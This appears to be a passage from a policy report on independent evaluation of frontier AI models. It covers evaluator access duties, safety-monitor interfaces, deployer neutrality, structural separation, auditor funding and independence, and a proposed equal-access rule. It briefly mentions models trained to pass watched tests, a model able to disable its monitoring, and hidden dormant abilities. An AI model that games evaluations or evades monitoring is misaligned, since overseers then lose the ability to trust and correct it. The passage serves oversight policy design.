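Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the bill. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a standards body for testing models, an idea that Google DeepMind's chief executive modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American law requires most brokerage firms to join that authority, so an AI version that companies could leave would be much weaker. The pledge that companies made in the White House accord to work with outside auditors is also voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

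The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on developers' cooperation. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would start answering to two White House officials. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that this arrangement was informal, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

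Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders can't check the unpublished reports.

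The FRONTIER Act wouldn't remove this concern. An under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would license verifiers and rule on disputed redactions, and the bill would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests.

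## Whether access duties would make AI safer

To give outsiders more access than existing law does, lawmakers would have to create new duties. They could require developers to admit accredited evaluators, provide interfaces for independent safety tools, or treat deployers equally. They could also order structural separation, for example between models and applications. Each measure could make AI safer but also carries its own danger.

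| Duty | Main danger | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit accredited evaluators | Stolen weights and leaked secrets | Testing on secure machines at the developer | Slower work, which the developer may be able to watch |
| Provide interfaces for safety tools | Competitors copy the model from its reasoning text | Running outside monitors where the text can't leave | Toolmakers can't study their own mistakes |
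| Treat deployers equally | Providers hesitate to cut off dangerous customers | Immediate suspension, with reasons afterwards | An innocent company may lose days of business |
| Separate models from applications | Nobody acts on a shared fault | Written duties and deadlines | More contracts, more staff and slower changes |

### Access for evaluators

A duty to admit evaluators would matter most when a developer expects a bad result, because the developer then has the strongest reason to refuse them. But each evaluator given access to a model's weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack.

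Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a hidden fault that would cause $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $200 million. Each evaluator has an even chance of finding the fault. The first evaluator prevents $100 million of expected harm, the second $50 million and the third $25 million. If each evaluator adds a 0.1% chance of a theft that would cause $20 billion of harm, each adds $20 million of expected harm. A fourth evaluator would prevent only $12.5 million, so the public does best with three. If secure machines cut the chance of theft to 0.01% per evaluator, the best number rises to six.

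This assumes that the evaluators make unrelated mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it audits will probably share its blind spots. In the example, if the two evaluators' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluator would prevent $25 million of harm instead of $50 million. METR faced this risk in the Hugging Face inquiry when it used OpenAI's models to help analyse the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. An evaluator could reduce the risk by running another company's open-weight model on the secure machines.

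Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean rooms" from company mergers, where selected people examine confidential material in an isolated place and stay out of decisions where having seen it could create a conflict of interest. They also want to stop the developer from watching the tests, since the developer could then train its model to pass them. The technology for protecting both the developer's material and the evaluator's tests is immature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried one such system by January 2026, but only on small models outside commercial use.

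A weak audit could also do harm if customers stop checking a model because somebody has certified it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of how AI systems fit together, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over 66% were only concepts or proposals. If the law required access before good audit methods existed, it might mostly produce certificates without making AI safer.

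### Interfaces for safety tools

Requiring providers to offer interfaces would let customers replace a provider's filter with a better one and give outside monitors the same data as the provider's own monitor. The model's raw reasoning text is probably the most valuable thing to share, but it is also what a competitor would most like to copy.

A provider could run the toolmaker's monitor on its own servers and send out only the alerts. That would protect the reasoning text, but the toolmaker would have to hand its software to a company that may sell a competing product. When the monitor raised a false alarm, the toolmaker couldn't read the text to find out why. An independent cloud company could host the monitor and the text instead, but a third firm would then have to protect the text.

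Replaceable filters also make it less clear who is responsible for a harmful answer. A rule could let a customer turn off the provider's filter only after the replacement passed a published test, and then make the customer responsible for any harmful answers the replacement missed. Someone would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed significantly, which would be expensive for a small toolmaker.

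### Equal treatment for deployers

The sample law in Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality proposal would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability and access to new versions, and would count the provider's own applications as customers. When computing power ran short, a provider could not favour its own products or companies it had invested in. It also could not use a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf.

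Access duties would benefit safety indirectly. A deployer has less reason to keep quiet about a model's faults if its supplier can't cut it off for complaining. An evaluator with an ordinary account might also gain some protection if a regulator decided the evaluator was similarly situated to other customers.

The sample law doesn't require providers to serve companies that are on sanctions lists or controlled by foreign adversaries. But its clause on misuse seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it means only that the law doesn't *require* providers to guard against fraud, crime and security incidents. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend that the law doesn't *prevent* providers from doing so, since they list misuse among the exceptions in their main text. Under the current wording, a provider would have to argue that cutting off a suspected hacker was reasonable, and might wait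 too long for legal advice before acting.

A better clause would let the provider suspend an account at once and give its reasons within, say, five working days. A regulator could then order the provider to restore access and pay compensation. Even with compensation, a start-up might not survive a mistaken suspension.

Equal access to new versions could also interfere with gradual release, in which a provider gives a model to a few customers first and watches for faults. To avoid this, the provider could choose the first group by lot and include its own applications in the draw. It would then lose the head start that now helps its products, and perhaps some of the revenue that pays for its models.

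Besanson proposes a narrower rule than the sample law, which covers every company that offers a foundation model, however small. Besanson would regulate a provider only when customers depend heavily on its model, it competes with them in several markets, switching is expensive, and there is evidence of discrimination. Small differences in service would be legal, partly because nobody can measure them reliably. This would spare small developers much paperwork, but a regulator would need evidence of discrimination before it could apply the rule that makes discrimination easier to detect.

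### When a restriction is about safety

Besanson also sets three conditions for treating a restricted release as a genuine safety measure:

- The provider publishes its reasons before the restriction starts.
- It admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors.
- It publishes the technical conditions for a wider release and reviews them regularly.

Besanson judged that Project Glasswing met all three conditions in April 2026. The conditions are sensible, and a provider that wanted only to hurt its competitors would find the second hard to meet.

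A provider could publish a persuasive reason for restricting a model, admit a few competitors and set release conditions it never expected to meet, all without anyone testing whether the model is dangerous. An independent evaluator should therefore compare the restricted model with those already on sale, and repeat the comparison every few months. If other companies were selling equally capable models, the restriction would add little protection.

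The second condition can also conflict with safety. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use the model. The chance that at least one does so is about 11% with 12 partners and about 39% with 50. A provider might therefore have good reason to refuse the fiftieth applicant, even if that applicant needed access as much as the first did. The provider could instead offer to scan the applicant's software itself. This would protect the applicant's customers without giving the applicant access to the model, but the applicant would have to show its code to a possible competitor.

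### Separating models from applications

Structural separation addresses the motive for foreclosure, because a developer that doesn't own a coding tool has none to protect from rivals. Separating cloud companies from developers could also make them better checks on each other.

Besides separation and equal treatment, Narechania and Sitaraman's antimonopoly programme includes price regulation, interoperability rules and "public options" (government-provided alternatives to private services). They argue that AI can be regulated despite its rapid change, because the industry's basic structure doesn't change as quickly as the models do. They also suggest that problems such as bias and poor privacy may partly result from weak competition.

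The public option might be the most useful part of this programme for evaluators. Publicly funded computing power would let them run large tests on open-weight models without credits from a company they assess. Separation would not reduce their dependence on each developer's permission.

Separation could also make some faults harder to fix. A developer that runs its own application can see how people misuse the model, then change the model and the application together. After a split, the two companies would need a contract that set out who had to act, as the Hatfield derailment showed. Besanson considers separation a last resort because it would end the savings from running the businesses together.

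*AI Partnerships and Competition*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that partnerships with large technology firms often help competition by giving start-ups money, computing power and customers, and that evidence of harm is limited. This is a fair objection to banning investments like Amazon's in Anthropic, since a ban might leave fewer independent developers. It is a weaker objection to rules on how a provider treats its customers, because those rules would still allow the investments. BT's arrangement with Openreach was a similar compromise, in which Openreach had separate management but BT still owned it.

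### Are a few integrated firms easier to supervise?

If access duties help more companies compete, they might make AI less safe. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes how competition can push developers to release models early and spend less on safety research. It also reports the argument that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. A regulator with 60 inspectors could put 20 in each of three companies, but only five in each of twelve.

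Vipra and Korinek answer that concentration has its own dangers. A few very profitable companies could afford to build powerful models faster than many smaller ones. They would also have more money for lobbying, so even a regulator with plenty of inspectors might have little power to act on what they found.

A single dominant model would also expose every customer to the same faults. Suppose each model has a 5% chance per year of a serious hidden fault. If one model serves all customers, all of them are affected in 5% of years. If four models with unrelated faults serve a quarter each, some customers are affected in about 19% of years, but the chance that all are affected in the same year is about six in a million. The average number of affected customers is the same in both cases. Whether having four models is better depends on how much worse one failure everywhere would be than four smaller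 ones. For hospitals or banks, it would probably be much worse.

Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to new companies while holding leading developers to strict safety standards, as governments do with public utilities. They warn that compliance costs burden small companies more, which is a reason to exempt developers far behind the leaders.

The argument for fewer firms is also weaker against access duties than it first appears, because the duties mostly affect parts of the stack other than model development. Equal treatment would help companies that build on models, few of which will train a leading model. Admitting evaluators doesn't add any developers. Separation is the duty most likely to change the number of companies racing to build the best model. It could reduce that number by cutting off investment or increase it by opening the market.

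Competition law could hinder safety if it stopped developers from agreeing to slow down or share information about dangers. An article in Lawfare describes developers' fear that such cooperation would attract antitrust investigators, and quotes a request from Anthropic for clearer rules. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) assesses 14 kinds of cooperation against the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, which carries fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. These include shared technical standards and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence. The paper concludes that carefully designed cooperation should avoid serious legal trouble in most cases, partly because EU law exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition.

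An access duty could make some of this cooperation easier. If the law sets the standard for admitting evaluators, developers don't have to agree on one among themselves. An independent body could also collect reports of faults and pass on the safety information without the commercial details. Developers would still need oversight, because they could use a joint standard to exclude strict evaluators.

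### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* ranks auditors by who controls them. A company that reviews itself ranks lowest, followed by a second team under the same managers and then an outside organisation that the company pays. An auditor ranks highest if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it can enforce its access rights. The audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms.

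The best evidence that this matters comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. The state could ban auditors who cheated, and no auditor could stay with the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one would normally have cost, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

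The study covered 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. Under the new rules, each factory was randomly assigned an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

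Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. The new rules cut false passes by 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest drops at the dirtiest factories. But about 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year, and the reform had no clear effect on that share.

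Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can tell how much the random choice, the central fund or the repeat readings each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think each part depends on the others. Without repeat readings, for example, a factory could bribe the auditor it was assigned.

An AI version of the Gujarat experiment would be harder to run. A second team could repeat 20% of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model, but it couldn't check a judgement about future risk in the same way. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a handful of organisations can assess a leading AI developer. Random assignment would still stop the developer from choosing its evaluator, but if there were only four evaluators, the developer could get to know them all quite well.

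Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money for audits, including insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but don't recommend one. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that the most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. A $3 million levy would be 0.06% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion. An insurer would want an accurate assessment, but only of the losses it had to cover. If a policy paid out at most $1 billion, the insurer would care little whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

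A levy seems better for the largest risks, as long as neither the developers nor a single politician controls the fund. It would also make evaluators less dependent on fees from a few clients. Auditing rules in other industries often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. An evaluator with seven equal clients would get about 14% from each, which is already above the lower threshold.

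### A rule on equal access for evaluators

The rule in this example applies equivalence of inputs to evaluation by requiring a developer to give accredited evaluators whatever its own risk team gets. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is already fairly close to this, so the rule is probably workable. But Anthropic can end that arrangement, and no other developer has to offer one.

| Part of the rule | Requirement | Likely evasion |
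|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | An independent body accredits evaluators and assigns two by lot for three years | Objecting to every strict evaluator |
| Model versions | Every version the risk team can use, including unfinished and internal ones | Moving risk work to another team or company |
| Timing | Access within one working day of the risk team, and at least 20 working days before release | Giving the risk team access late |
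| Security | The same background checks, devices and rooms as the risk team | Tightening security until nobody can work |
| Redactions | The developer proposes cuts and an arbiter decides within ten working days | Marking almost everything as secret |
| Measurement | A public log of requests, answers and delays | Handling difficult requests by telephone |

Suppose a developer's risk team starts testing a new version on a Monday morning. By Tuesday evening, both evaluators must have the same version, the same tools and the team's earlier test results. If the evaluators find that the model can disable its monitoring, they tell the developer and the regulator on the same day. The developer can ask the arbiter to remove details that would help an attacker, but it can't remove the conclusion. The public report must mark each cut and give a general reason for it.

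The developer could object to one evaluator without giving a reason, because a real conflict of interest may be hard to prove. It would need evidence to object to any others. Evaluators could not own shares in the developer or do other paid work for it. They would also have to complete a waiting period before taking a job there, which might put off some good applicants.

Defining the risk team by its work would make the rule harder to evade by reorganising. Anyone who assesses whether a model is safe to train, use or release would count as part of the team, including people at a parent company or contractor. Integration makes the rule more complicated. At Google, for example, relevant tests might take place in the cloud business or the Search team as well as in the model laboratory.

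A more serious evasion is for a developer to restrict its own risk team's access to models and computing power. If the team waits three weeks for a model, the developer can make evaluators wait three weeks too and still comply. The minimum of 20 working days before release limits this, and the rule would need a similar minimum for computing power. For models that the developer never releases, the 20 days could run from the start of wide internal use. That would slow some internal projects, and developers in a close race would resent it.

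The arbiter could charge the developer for each failed redaction request, so that marking everything as secret became expensive. The arbiter would need technical staff who could recognise a real trade secret, and they would be another possible source of leaks. If the developer withheld evidence without a good reason, the evaluators would assume that it was unfavourable and explain this in their report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Financial auditors have a similar practice.

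A phone request would appear in the log only if somebody wrote it down, so evaluators should confirm each one in writing. Since evaluators make too few requests for statistics to be very informative, the regulator would have to compare each refusal with what the risk team had received.

Staffing the scheme looks possible. It would need 42 people, six at each of seven developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation for nonprofits and governments. But many of them already had other work, and the developers can pay more.

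Equal access also can't give evaluators anything that the risk team has never asked for, so if the team has never fine-tuned the model to look for dormant abilities, the evaluators would have no right to do so. The rule should let evaluators request extra tests, with the arbiter weighing the likely benefit against the risk of theft. The developer would probably resist these requests most, because they could reveal dangers that it had not looked for.
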